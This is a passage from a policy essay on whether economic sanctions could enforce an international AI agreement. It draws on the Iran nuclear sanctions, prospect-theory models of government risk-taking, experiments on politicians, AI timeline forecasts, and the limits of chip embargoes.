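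Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. With these limits, it would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions and accepted some enrichment, although the Security Council had demanded that Iran stop it entirely. The result resembles the partial concession that Drezner's model predicts between rivals. Sanctions were one cause, and another was the Obama administration's decision to separate its nuclear demands from its complaints about missiles and Iran's foreign policy, which let Iran meet the nuclear demands without settling the other disputes. Miller also acknowledges that inducements were important.

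Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and restored American sanctions. Iran's oil exports at times fell below half a million barrels a day, and its economy shrank by somewhere between 5% and 12% over two years. These losses were comparable to those of 2012 and 2013, but Iran made no nuclear concession. It kept to the deal's limits for a year, began to exceed them in 2019, and from 2021 enriched uranium to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, would weigh inadvertent risks like this one alongside a policy's chance of success. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) blamed the administration for raising the danger it had meant to reduce.

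The most likely reason for the difference is what Iran could expect in return for concessions. In 2013 it could get sanctions relief by limiting only its nuclear programme, under an agreement that six other governments would sign. In 2018 the United States made twelve demands, which also covered missiles and Iran's allies abroad. It had just abandoned the previous agreement, so Iran had less reason to think that conceding would end the sanctions. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese refineries later bought more of Iran's oil, and its exports recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024.

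Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That was enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block them with a veto. The two countries tried and failed to win a delay, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Both governments refused to recognise them, and the deal could not make them stop trading with Iran.

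The states imposing sanctions on Iran protected themselves from high oil prices in both campaigns. The American law behind the 2012 sanctions took full effect only if the president found that the world had enough oil from other countries, and it exempted buyers who cut their purchases significantly. American oil production rose between 2011 and 2013 by more than Iran's exports fell. In November 2018 Trump let eight buyers continue importing Iranian oil for six months, saying that he did not want to push oil to $100 or $150 a barrel. Presidents of both parties had called an Iranian bomb unacceptable, but they limited the sanctions to avoid a large rise in petrol prices.

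### How far the precedent extends to AI

The deterrent effect that Miller found could carry over to countries that rely on American chips and protection. A Gulf state or a small European one would have a great deal to lose by hosting a forbidden training run, and a law that made the penalty nearly automatic might dissuade it from trying. By the same reasoning, a state that breaks an AI agreement after such a law has passed will probably have expected the sanctions and decided it could bear them, so the agreement's members should not count on measures they announced in advance to change its mind.

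A leading AI power would be harder to sanction than these states. China's economy is more than forty times as large as Iran's. Neither the United States nor China has a patron that could threaten it as Washington threatened Seoul. The state imposing sanctions would also face larger losses than some wheat sales or a rise in the oil price that shale producers could offset.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its economic benefits. A bomb deters attack but does not make a country richer. For Iran or Libya, giving up the programme meant more trade and growth, so economic pressure gave them a reason to stop. A government that stops a large AI project may be giving up growth as well as security. Suppose it values the security benefit at 4 units and the expected growth at 5. Sanctions that did 6 units of harm would be enough to stop a bomb project with the same security benefit, but not the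 AI project, which is worth 9.

A country without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's, and a country that builds them late still gets most of their protection. Neither is true of AI if the first state to succeed dominates the rest. A sanctioned state that believes this has no substitute to accept in exchange for stopping its AI program, except perhaps a promise that its rival will stop too.

The great powers also mostly imposed nonproliferation on other states. The NPT let five states keep their weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on it because neither had to disarm first. An AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest states themselves, and sanctions have never stopped such a state from seeking nuclear weapons.

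China's own nuclear programme is the closest example of such a case. The United States had embargoed nearly all trade with China since 1950, and Moscow withdrew its nuclear advisers in 1960, during a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Some Chinese leaders wanted to suspend the programme, but the foreign minister, Chen Yi, argued that China should build the bomb even if its people had to pawn their trousers. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, despite the embargo and the loss of Soviet help, when it was far poorer and more isolated than it is now. The case is not a fair test of whether sanctions can induce compliance, because the embargo began with the Korean War and did not offer relief in exchange for nuclear restraint.

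## Fear of loss and the willingness to take risks

Under the two-threshold model, Pakistan and North Korea may have kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions simply because the weapons were worth more to them than the sanctions cost. But the model doesn't include attitudes to risk, so a guaranteed loss of 2% of GDP is equivalent to a 5% chance of losing 40%, since both average 2%. Most people in experiments don't treat such losses as equivalent, and if leaders resemble them, the size of the stakes alone cannot predict what a government will do.

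### How prospect theory values a choice

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave hypothetical choices to students and university staff, most of them in Israel. Of 95 respondents, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, about a month's income for a typical family, even though the gamble's expected loss was higher, at 3,200. But in another problem, most respondents chose to insure against a large, unlikely loss. Of 72 respondents, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a one in a thousand chance of losing 5,000.

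Prospect theory explains such choices with a few assumptions. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually their present position but can be what they expected to have. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so losing 40 feels less than ten times as bad as losing 4. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

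Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, turned these assumptions into formulas and fitted them to the choices of 25 graduate students. With the students' median values, the value of an outcome *x* is

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The 2.25 is loss aversion, and the exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit count for less. A probability *p* receives the weight

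*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / [*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*]^(1/*g*),

where *g* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.11, more than double its probability, while a 50% chance gets only 0.45. To score a gamble with one possible loss, multiply the value of that loss by its weight.

### Two dangers with the same expected loss

Suppose sanctions would cost the state imposing them 2% of GDP for certain and would completely remove the danger from a forbidden project. The state can pay, or do nothing and accept the risk.

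| Danger if the sender does nothing | Expected loss | Score of paying 2 | Score of doing nothing | Choice | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing 40 | 2 | −4.1 | −6.4 | Pays | 3.3 |
| 50% chance of losing 4 | 2 | −4.1 | −3.5 | Gambles | 1.6 |

A government that compared only averages would be indifferent in both rows. With the 1992 values, a government's cost tolerance is twice as high for the remote disaster as for the likely setback. The difference comes from the probability weights and the flattening of the value curve. Loss aversion doesn't contribute, because every outcome is a loss and the factor of 2.25 cancels out.

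The first row resembles the catastrophe belief, and the second resembles a mild dominance belief, in which the rival will quite possibly get ahead but do limited harm. How officials describe a violation could therefore decide whether the sender enforces the rule, even if the estimated average damage stays the same. A minister who wanted sanctions would be more likely to win support by warning of a one in twenty chance of ruin than an even chance of a bad decade.

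The result changes if sanctions reduce the danger without removing it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students about "probabilistic insurance", which costs half the usual premium but has an even chance of not paying out. They told the students to assume that ordinary insurance was barely worth its price, and 80% refused the probabilistic kind. Suppose that spending 2 on sanctions cuts the chance of losing 40 from 10% to 5%. The average benefit is the same as in the first row, but spending now scores −10.4 and doing nothing −9.8, so the sender does nothing. Denial usually only reduces the danger, so it may be harder to persuade a cabinet to adopt it than its average benefit suggests.

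The result in the first row is also fragile. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The general pattern held, but the estimates varied widely, partly depending on how researchers had asked the question. With the paper's average values, the government is nearly indifferent about the 5% danger, leaning very slightly towards the gamble, and it still gambles on the 50% danger. The prediction that governments take risks over a probable loss is therefore the more reliable of the two.

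The formulas are of little help for much smaller probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman thought their weighting function was a good approximation only between 5% and 95%, and noted that people may either greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it. A cabinet told of a one in a thousand chance of extinction might do either. The value curve may also stop flattening if the larger loss is intolerable, according to the 1979 paper, so a government that considered human extinction intolerable would accept greater losses to prevent it than the table suggests.

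### A target that is already losing

Suppose a target has lost 6 to sanctions, and the sender offers to restore 3 if the target stops its project. If the target refuses, it has an even chance of recovering all 6, perhaps because the coalition breaks up, or nothing.

If the target judges outcomes against its position before the sanctions, stopping is a certain loss of 3, which scores −5.9 against −4.9 for continuing, so it continues. If it has become used to being poorer, the same offer is a certain gain of 3, which scores 2.6 against 2.0 for continuing, so it stops. The sender would have to restore about 3.6 to persuade the target in the first case and only 2.2 in the second.

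Jack Levy, a political scientist who has written on prospect theory and international relations since the early 1990s, argued that people get used to gains faster than to losses. A sanctioned government may therefore compare its situation with its old prosperity for years and see partial relief as a poor bargain. However, the evidence for this from actual governments depends mostly on interpretation.

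A small chance of success need not discourage such a government either. Suppose continuing brings a 95% chance of losing 10 and a 5% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss is 9.5, but with the 1992 values the government would continue if stopping meant losing more than 8.3, because it puts a good deal of weight on the small chance of losing nothing.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 is the standard example of a sanctioned state taking a desperate risk. The United States froze Japanese assets that July and soon cut off oil exports, which had met about four fifths of Japan's needs. Japan's naval chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation that might kill him. Japan's leaders knew that the United States had a far larger economy, and several doubted that Japan could win a long war. They attacked anyway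 because the alternative was to give up much of what Japan had conquered in China.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer suggests that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than expected, like a gambler who doubles down when he is losing. That September, after Russian forces retreated rapidly near Kharkiv, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. But a shortage of soldiers might have led even a leader with no psychological bias to call up more.

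A violator of an AI agreement could be in a similar position. If it had started the forbidden project because it was behind, sanctions would be a second loss, and it could hope to make up for both if the project succeeded.

### "Winning the race" and "not falling behind"

These two phrases can describe the same policy, but they suggest different reference points. Suppose an agreement would keep two AI powers level, while a race would leave each of them either 10 points ahead or 10 points behind, with equal odds. The average outcome for each is the same under the race as under the agreement. A government's choice then depends on which position it considers normal.

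| Position the government considers normal | Score of the agreement | Score of racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0 | −4.6 | Agreement |
| 10 ahead | −17.1 | −14.3 | Race |
| 10 behind | 7.6 | 5.9 | Agreement |

Loss aversion matters in the first row, where the possible defeat weighs more than twice as heavily as the possible victory. A government that only wants to avoid falling behind should like an agreement that guarantees it won't. In the second row, the government takes its lead for granted, so parity feels like a defeat, and it would rather gamble than accept parity.

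The theory predicts that a government will be cautious about pursuing victory if it sees victory as a gain beyond its present position, but will count anything less as a loss if it already expects to win. Donald Trump's insistence, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the United States is leading "and will continue to do so" sounds more like the second view. If the US government sees victory this way, it would need either large compensation or a fear of catastrophe to accept equality with China.

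An agreement that froze the present gap would please the leader but give the laggard the same reason to gamble. A laggard that considers equality normal would see a permanent loss of 10, and would prefer an even chance of catching up or falling 20 behind. If the leader's reference point is its lead and the laggard's is equality, any gap they agree on will look like a loss to at least one of them. Negotiators could try to offer benefits from outside the race, such as trade or access to supervised compute, or persuade both governments to compare the agreement with disaster rather than victory.

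Falling behind could lead to risks other than racing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automating decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Experiments on politicians

Students choosing between sums of money face a very different decision from a president choosing sanctions, so several researchers have run similar tests on people in office. They usually use the "Asian disease" problem, in which an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, while the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A second version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so that the first programme lets 400 people die.

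Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested this on members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens.

| Group | Chose the gamble when told of lives saved | Chose the gamble when told of deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
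| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

This is a large effect for a change of wording. It was clear among the Belgians and Canadians but not among the 29 Israeli members, a group too small to support a firm conclusion. When 36 research teams repeated the original problem with ordinary participants, the effect remained, but on average it was distinctly smaller than in the first experiment.

Politicians in other countries responded in much the same way. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen) found that the wording of a choice changed the stated preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States. Reminding them that they answered to voters also made some of them more willing to take risks. *In “A League of Their Own?”* (Vis and Stolwijk) compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and found that the two groups made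 mostly similar judgments and decisions.

Politicians may handle probabilities better than other people do. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) tested Dutch members of parliament and found that they departed from expected-value reasoning in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, by Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, reports the same about another group of politicians and students. According to Vis and Stolwijk, the Dutch members were less inclined to exaggerate small chances.

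That matters for the 5% danger because if a government gave the 5% its true weight but otherwise followed the 1992 formula, doing nothing would score −2.9 and paying would score −4.1. The government would then gamble in both rows of the first table. Experienced politicians might therefore be no easier than anyone else to talk out of a gamble, and harder to frighten with an unlikely disaster.

A second experiment by Sheffer and colleagues offers only weak evidence that leaders chase losses. In its scenario, a government had lent $500 million to small businesses and recovered less than it expected, and officials wanted another $100 million to get the rest back. Of 382 politicians, 84% agreed, compared with 71% of citizens. But the officials predicted that the new money would recover the whole shortfall and pay for itself, so agreeing was sensible for anyone who believed them. Politicians were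 also no keener to continue after a larger loss. Support was 86% after a shortfall of $50 million and 81% after one of $200 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, by the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, comes closer to foreign policy. He tested political and military leaders attending a programme at Harvard, along with similar people from the Boston area. Fear of losing status made participants more likely to put further money into a failing investment, but those with more power were less prone to this. A violator that saw compliance as public humiliation might keep violating for longer, so the sender has a reason to let it stop quietly.

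None of these participants risked anything comparable to a trade war. The experimenters also usually told them the exact odds, but no one can give a cabinet the exact odds of losing control of an AI system.

### Carter's rescue mission

Historical studies have the opposite weakness. The stakes were real, but researchers cannot rerun the decision with different wording. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) examines American decisions in several crises. Its best-known case is Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Tehran.

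Iranian militants seized the American embassy in November 1979. Carter froze Iran's assets, stopped buying its oil and later banned most exports to it. But after five months, more than fifty Americans were still captive and he was losing support at home. In April 1980 he approved a complicated rescue by helicopter and plane. Equipment failed in the desert, a helicopter hit a transport plane during the withdrawal, and eight servicemen died.

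McDermott argues that Carter compared his position with the one before the hostages were seized, so he was facing a loss and accepted a risky rescue mission that might reverse it. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the mission and resigned. She argues that Vance had a different reference point because he thought the hostages were fairly safe and would eventually come home. She finds the opposite pattern in the Suez crisis of 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower was in a comfortable position and avoided risks that Britain and France were willing to take.

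The case is useful because Carter had imposed the sanctions himself, and they had failed to bring quick compliance. A government that grows impatient with its sanctions may turn to something more dangerous, even if the sanctions cost it little. Jeffrey Taliaferro reached a compatible conclusion in *Balancing Risks* (2004), which studies German, Japanese and American interventions in distant regions. He found that leaders were more willing to take risks to avoid losing power or prestige than to gain more of it, and that they tended to persist when an intervention went badly.

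### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics object that a historian can usually find a reference point that makes prospect theory fit. Levy himself raised this problem early on. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticize selective modelling and after-the-fact explanations, and propose a step-by-step procedure to prevent them.

China showed restraint after the American chip rule of November 2026, but fear of loss could have explained retaliation just as well. If Chinese leaders compared their position with the week before, they had suffered a loss and should have been inclined to gamble on retaliation. If they compared it with the trade war of 2025, the truce was a gain and they should have protected it, which fits the restraint they showed.

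It is best to establish a leader's reference point from private minutes and plans before looking at the decision. Speeches are a poorer guide, since leaders choose their words to persuade. Even then, the reference point may be something other than national power. Linde and Vis found that the reference point of Dutch members of parliament depended more on votes than on policy. A president who expects to lose the next election might therefore risk a confrontation even when his country is comfortably ahead.

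Another objection is that states are not individuals, and a group might correct its members' errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in large online experiments in which groups, some with a leader and some without, made decisions together. Groups were as prone as individuals to take risks when facing losses, and perhaps more so. Earlier experiments on groups had mixed results, and strangers meeting online lack the files, staff and rivalries of a real cabinet. Elizabeth Saunders's *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) looks at how decisions in war are affected by the balance of experience between leaders and their advisers, which experiments on strangers cannot reproduce. Even so, the 2022 findings put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that groups correct this bias.

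The strongest objection to explaining the historical cases with prospect theory is that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning often predicts the same behaviour. Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Japan's leaders made a reasoned choice between two very bad options. Their oil was running out, so waiting would have weakened them further. A state falling behind in AI may likewise act because its chances will be worse next year, without any distortion in its judgment. Ordinary reasoning can also explain paying 2 to avoid a small chance of ruin, much as people do when they buy fire insurance. Renshon, who wrote with Kahneman about biases that favour war, cautions in Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* that such biases are not the main explanation for decisions to fight.

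Defenders of the fear-of-loss explanation can point out that cost-benefit reasoning cannot explain why the share of politicians who gambled in the experiments nearly doubled when the wording changed but the outcomes did not. But each politician read only one version of the problem. James Druckman found in 2004 that such effects often shrank or disappeared when people also heard the opposite wording or discussed the choice with others who had. In a real argument over sanctions, the trade ministry would stress the certain cost and the security services would stress the danger, so most cabinets would hear both.

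## Slow sanctions and fast AI progress

A cabinet that has agreed to bear the cost of sanctions also needs them to work before the violator finishes its project. The two-threshold model leaves out this timing because it counts each side's costs only once. Some academic models have the same gap. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticizes William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg's 1988 model of how sanctions affect interest groups inside the target for lacking a time dimension. This omission may matter little in a dispute over fruit exports, but it matters much more if the target expects to win a decisive advantage in two years and the sanctions need four to do serious damage.

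### How long sanctions take to hurt

The damage from sanctions tends to build up over years. *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022) cites a 2015 study by Neuenkirch and Neumeier, which estimated that United Nations sanctions cut a target's growth by 2.0% at first and that the cumulative loss reached 26% over ten years. Part of that decline might have happened anyway, because the UN often sanctions countries that are at war. The 2022 paper also cites an estimate that comprehensive sanctions cost the target 4.2% of GDP on average.

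Concessions, when they come at all, can take much longer than the first losses.

| Target | Start of pressure | Concession | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Loan guarantees withheld, 1991 | Freeze on new settlements, 1992 | About a year |
| Iran | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | Interim nuclear agreement, November 2013 | Nearly 7 years |
| Iran | Oil and banking sanctions, 2012 | The same agreement | Under 2 years |
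| Libya | American embargo, 1986 | End of its nuclear programme, December 2003 | Nearly 18 years |
| Russia | Asset freezes and bank sanctions, February 2022 | None | Over 4 years so far |

The two rows for Iran suggest that a coalition that starts with mild sanctions and escalates may waste most of the time it has, though these few cases are not a representative sample. Iran made no lasting concession under the mild early measures, but began to bargain seriously within two years of losing more than half its oil exports. Even severe sanctions took more than a year to produce a partial concession. Iran has also lived with American sanctions of varying severity for most of the time since November 1979, as *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) recounts, and its system of government has survived them.

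Senders also give up. Hufbauer and colleagues counted 57 attempts between 1914 and 2000 to change a target's regime or make it democratic. In 37 of them, the sender lifted the sanctions, after six years on average, without achieving even part of its goal. Stopping a training run is a much smaller demand than giving up power, so these figures probably overstate how often a sender would fail over AI. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) modeled sanctions as ending either because the target complies or because the sender gives up. The two endings had different causes, so a sender can't assume that whatever weakens its target will also help the sender hold out.

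### Forecasts of one year and of fourteen

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters expected AI to pass important thresholds in less time than most sanctions have taken to produce concessions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

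The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate. Under the forecasters' own model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, and they have not settled on why the model was wrong. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

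Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (interview in Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

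Forecasts of AI progress can change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A coalition could negotiate a schedule of penalties when the target state expects to achieve AI dominance in five years, then find by ratification that the target expects to achieve it in two. There is little public evidence that any government has adopted these forecasts, but a government that did would have to judge its sanctions by them.

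### What an embargo leaves in place

An embargo on chips stops the flow of new ones, but the target keeps the stock it already has. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and recent estimates of the stock's growth are close to that figure. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

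Suppose a target's compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year, but an embargo stops every addition. The target would have 40% of the compute it expected after one year, 16% after two, and about 6% after three. Apart from any chips that break down, however, it would still have as much compute as when the embargo began. The several thousand chips in the imagined violation are a tiny part of what a leading AI power owns, so an embargo would slow only a project that needs more than its entire existing stock.

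Better algorithms meanwhile let the old chips do more. As a rough indication, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper hardware explains some of this, and the figures are for running models, not training them, so a lower number is safer here. If better algorithms alone tripled each chip's useful output every year, a project that needs 7.5 times today's output would take a year with new chips (2.5 × 3) and about 22 months without them. The second row of the table shows the case where research has doubled in speed, so the yearly gain from algorithms is ninefold (3 × 3).

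| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time without an embargo | Time with an embargo | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 22 months | 10 months |
| 9-fold | 8 months | 11 months | 3 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the less time an embargo gains. But the table assumes that research goes equally well with or without new chips, which is one of the main points Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably soon improve AI very quickly, even with a fixed amount of compute. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. If Erdil is right, an embargo also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need more chips for their experiments. But if Kokotajlo is right, an embargo imposed after AI has taken over the research may come too late to matter.

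An embargo would do more harm to a target that depends on running many AI agents at once. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power, partly because newer chips suit the work better. A target that expected the same growth but got none would end the year with 22% of the capacity it had planned for. Automated research needs many agents, so this shortfall might matter more than the one in raw computing power.

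The size of the stock also depends on the violator. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the United States broke an agreement, it would keep most of the world's AI chips however strictly the others embargoed it.

### What it costs to wait

Suppose a target has a stake of 20, meaning it values the prize at 20% of one year's GDP, and sanctions cost it 3% of GDP a year until it wins. If it expects to win in one year, it loses 3% in total by holding out. If it expects to need ten years, it loses 30%, which is more than the prize is worth. The third column below replaces the steady 3% with an annual loss that rises evenly from 2% in the first year to 26% in the tenth, roughly the path Neuenkirch and Neumeier found. The sender loses 1% a year.

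| Years until the prize | Target's total loss at 3% a year | Target's total loss if the damage builds up | Sender's total loss at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 37 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 140 | 10 |

If sanctions take a steady 3% of GDP a year, the target gives in only if the prize is more than about six and a half years away. If the damage builds up, the threshold falls to four years. Under either assumption, the target can easily hold out for one or two years. To outweigh a stake of 20 within a single year, sanctions would have to take a fifth of the target's GDP, nearly five times the average for comprehensive sanctions.

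The sender also loses less when the wait is short. Suppose that its stake is also 20 and that sanctions deny the target a fifth of its programme, which is worth 4 to the sender. If the prize is a year away, the sender loses only 1 by imposing sanctions, so it imposes them. If the prize is ten years away, the target would lose 30 by holding out, so it has reason to give in at once, and the sender would accept a total loss of 10 to make the threat believable. If the prize is five years away and the target's losses stay at 3% a year, the target would lose only 15, so it would hold out. The sender would then lose 5 for denial worth 4, so it does nothing. The range of waits over which the sender does nothing may be narrower in practice, because an embargo that lasts five years would probably deny more than a fifth of the programme.

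The target's past losses should not affect its choice, since it can't recover them by stopping. If its forecast still holds after a year of sanctions, it has one year less to wait and so more reason to continue than when it began. If the project falls behind schedule, the target has less reason to continue. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the embargo in the example would stretch a five-year project to about nine years and raise the cost of waiting from 15 to 27.5, so the target would give in. The same embargo would stretch a one-year project to 22 months and raise the cost from 3 to 5.5, and the target would carry on.

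Leaders will be unsure of the date, and their estimates could determine whether a target complies. A target that plans to hold out until the end of 2028 and then reconsider risks losing about 6. If it judges its chance of winning by then at 20%, the figure Erdil gives for an intelligence explosion anywhere, holding out is worth 4 and it should comply. At Kokotajlo's 50% or more, holding out is worth at least 10. Patel reports that the two men agreed there was no huge difference between their probabilities, but the difference is large enough to reverse the target's decision in this example. A sanctioned country's chance would also be lower than the whole world's, which helps the sender.

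### Would leaders absorb enormous costs?

A critic of the middle-power proposal, the plan for other countries to restrain the two superpowers, raised the same problem when its designers published it online. The critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would absorb enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. At 3% of GDP a year, a wait that long would cost between 6% and 15% of one year's GDP. A government with a stake of 20 would accept that, as the critic predicts, but one with a stake of 5 would give in if the wait were longer than twenty months. The prediction therefore depends on the assumption that leaders who expect superintelligence also expect to dominate with it.

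One of the designers replied that the criticism was reasonable and that the proposal includes a right of self-defence for this reason. The designer doubted that the coalition could form quickly enough to avoid using its harsher measures. If time was short, severe economic measures might still slow the superpowers' programmes while the middle powers built a more serious military deterrent.

If timelines are short, the reply relies mainly on denial rather than compliance. The time denial would gain depends on how fast algorithms improve, and ranged from three to ten months in the examples above. Countries seldom build a credible military deterrent that quickly, so the plan would work only if they had started well before the sanctions began. The plan is stronger if the superpowers' projects need far more chips than the superpowers already own, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea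 could then delay those projects for longer.

A target could also expect to recoup its losses after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, sums that seem very large today may later seem trivial. For example, if a target loses 3% of GDP a year for three years and AI then raises its output by 10%, the extra output makes up for the 9% loss in about eleven months.

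This reasoning has limits. A government cannot buy food or machine parts with future income unless someone lends it the money, and financial sanctions can close off most foreign lenders. It can borrow from its own citizens, but that doesn't replace missing imports. The government also recovers nothing if a rival finishes first. Patell and Guest stress that nobody knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. A government that gave it an even chance would have a stake of 10 instead of 20, and at 3% a year it would wait little more than three years.

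Patell and Guest argue that other countries would believe an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten their survival only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded what even an aggressive government hoped to gain. The same problem applies to punishing a violation. A fine of 10% of GDP, payable after the violation, would do little to deter a country that expected its economy to double, and a country that had come to dominate the others could refuse to pay. A penalty for an AI violation therefore has to hurt before the project succeeds.

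### Making sanctions faster

Members of an agreement could agree on penalties in advance and have them take effect automatically. Europe took more than three months after the invasion of Ukraine to agree on a ban on Russian seaborne crude, and more than nine to bring it into force. The UN sanctions on Iran returned about a month after three governments triggered the process in 2025, because negotiators had written the procedure ten years earlier. The table assumes that an unprepared coalition needs six months to discover a violation and six more to impose sanctions, and that the sanctions take another year to hurt the target badly.

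| Step | No preparation | Automatic penalties | Automatic penalties and early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover the violation | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Impose the sanctions | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Do severe damage | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 24 months | 19 months | 14 months |

Both remedies help, but neither removes the longest step, whose length depends on the target's stockpiles and savings. A coalition can shorten that step by starting with its harshest measures, though these usually cost the coalition the most too. Asset freezes are among the fastest measures, but a government planning a violation would remember that Russia's reserves were frozen in 2022 and move what assets it could beforehand. Those transfers might give other states some warning.

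As with the nuclear sanctions, automatic penalties may work better as a deterrent than as a punishment, because a government considering a violation can no longer hope that others will spend half a year arguing over whether to impose them. But governments can escape their own automatic rules, as the United States did with Pakistan's yearly certification and the food exemption of 1998. Under an automatic trigger, governments argue instead about whether a violation has happened and which goods should be exempt.

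A trigger can also go off by mistake. Unusual electricity use might come from a forbidden training run or from an ordinary data centre, and both sides would lose a great deal of trade over a false alarm. States could instead tie the penalty to something easier to establish, such as a refusal to admit inspectors within a week. A guilty government could still hide the evidence before letting them in, but it would have little time.

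An embargo generally leaves a country with the compute it already has, except for what it rents abroad. Chinese companies rent roughly one fifth of China's compute abroad, and the host countries could quickly cut it off. But China's government could move its most important work onto domestic chips before a violation, or reassign companies' domestic chips to the forbidden project afterwards. The loss would then fall mainly on ordinary users unless the project was very large.

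Earlier detection gives the other remedies more time to work. To detect projects, Scher and colleagues would combine chip sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, electricity monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblower protections. If a project takes a year and inspectors find it after two months instead of ten, the target faces ten months of sanctions instead of two. If sanctions cost the target 3% of GDP a year, its expected loss rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. That is still far below a stake of 20, but an embargo would also have ten months to slow the work.

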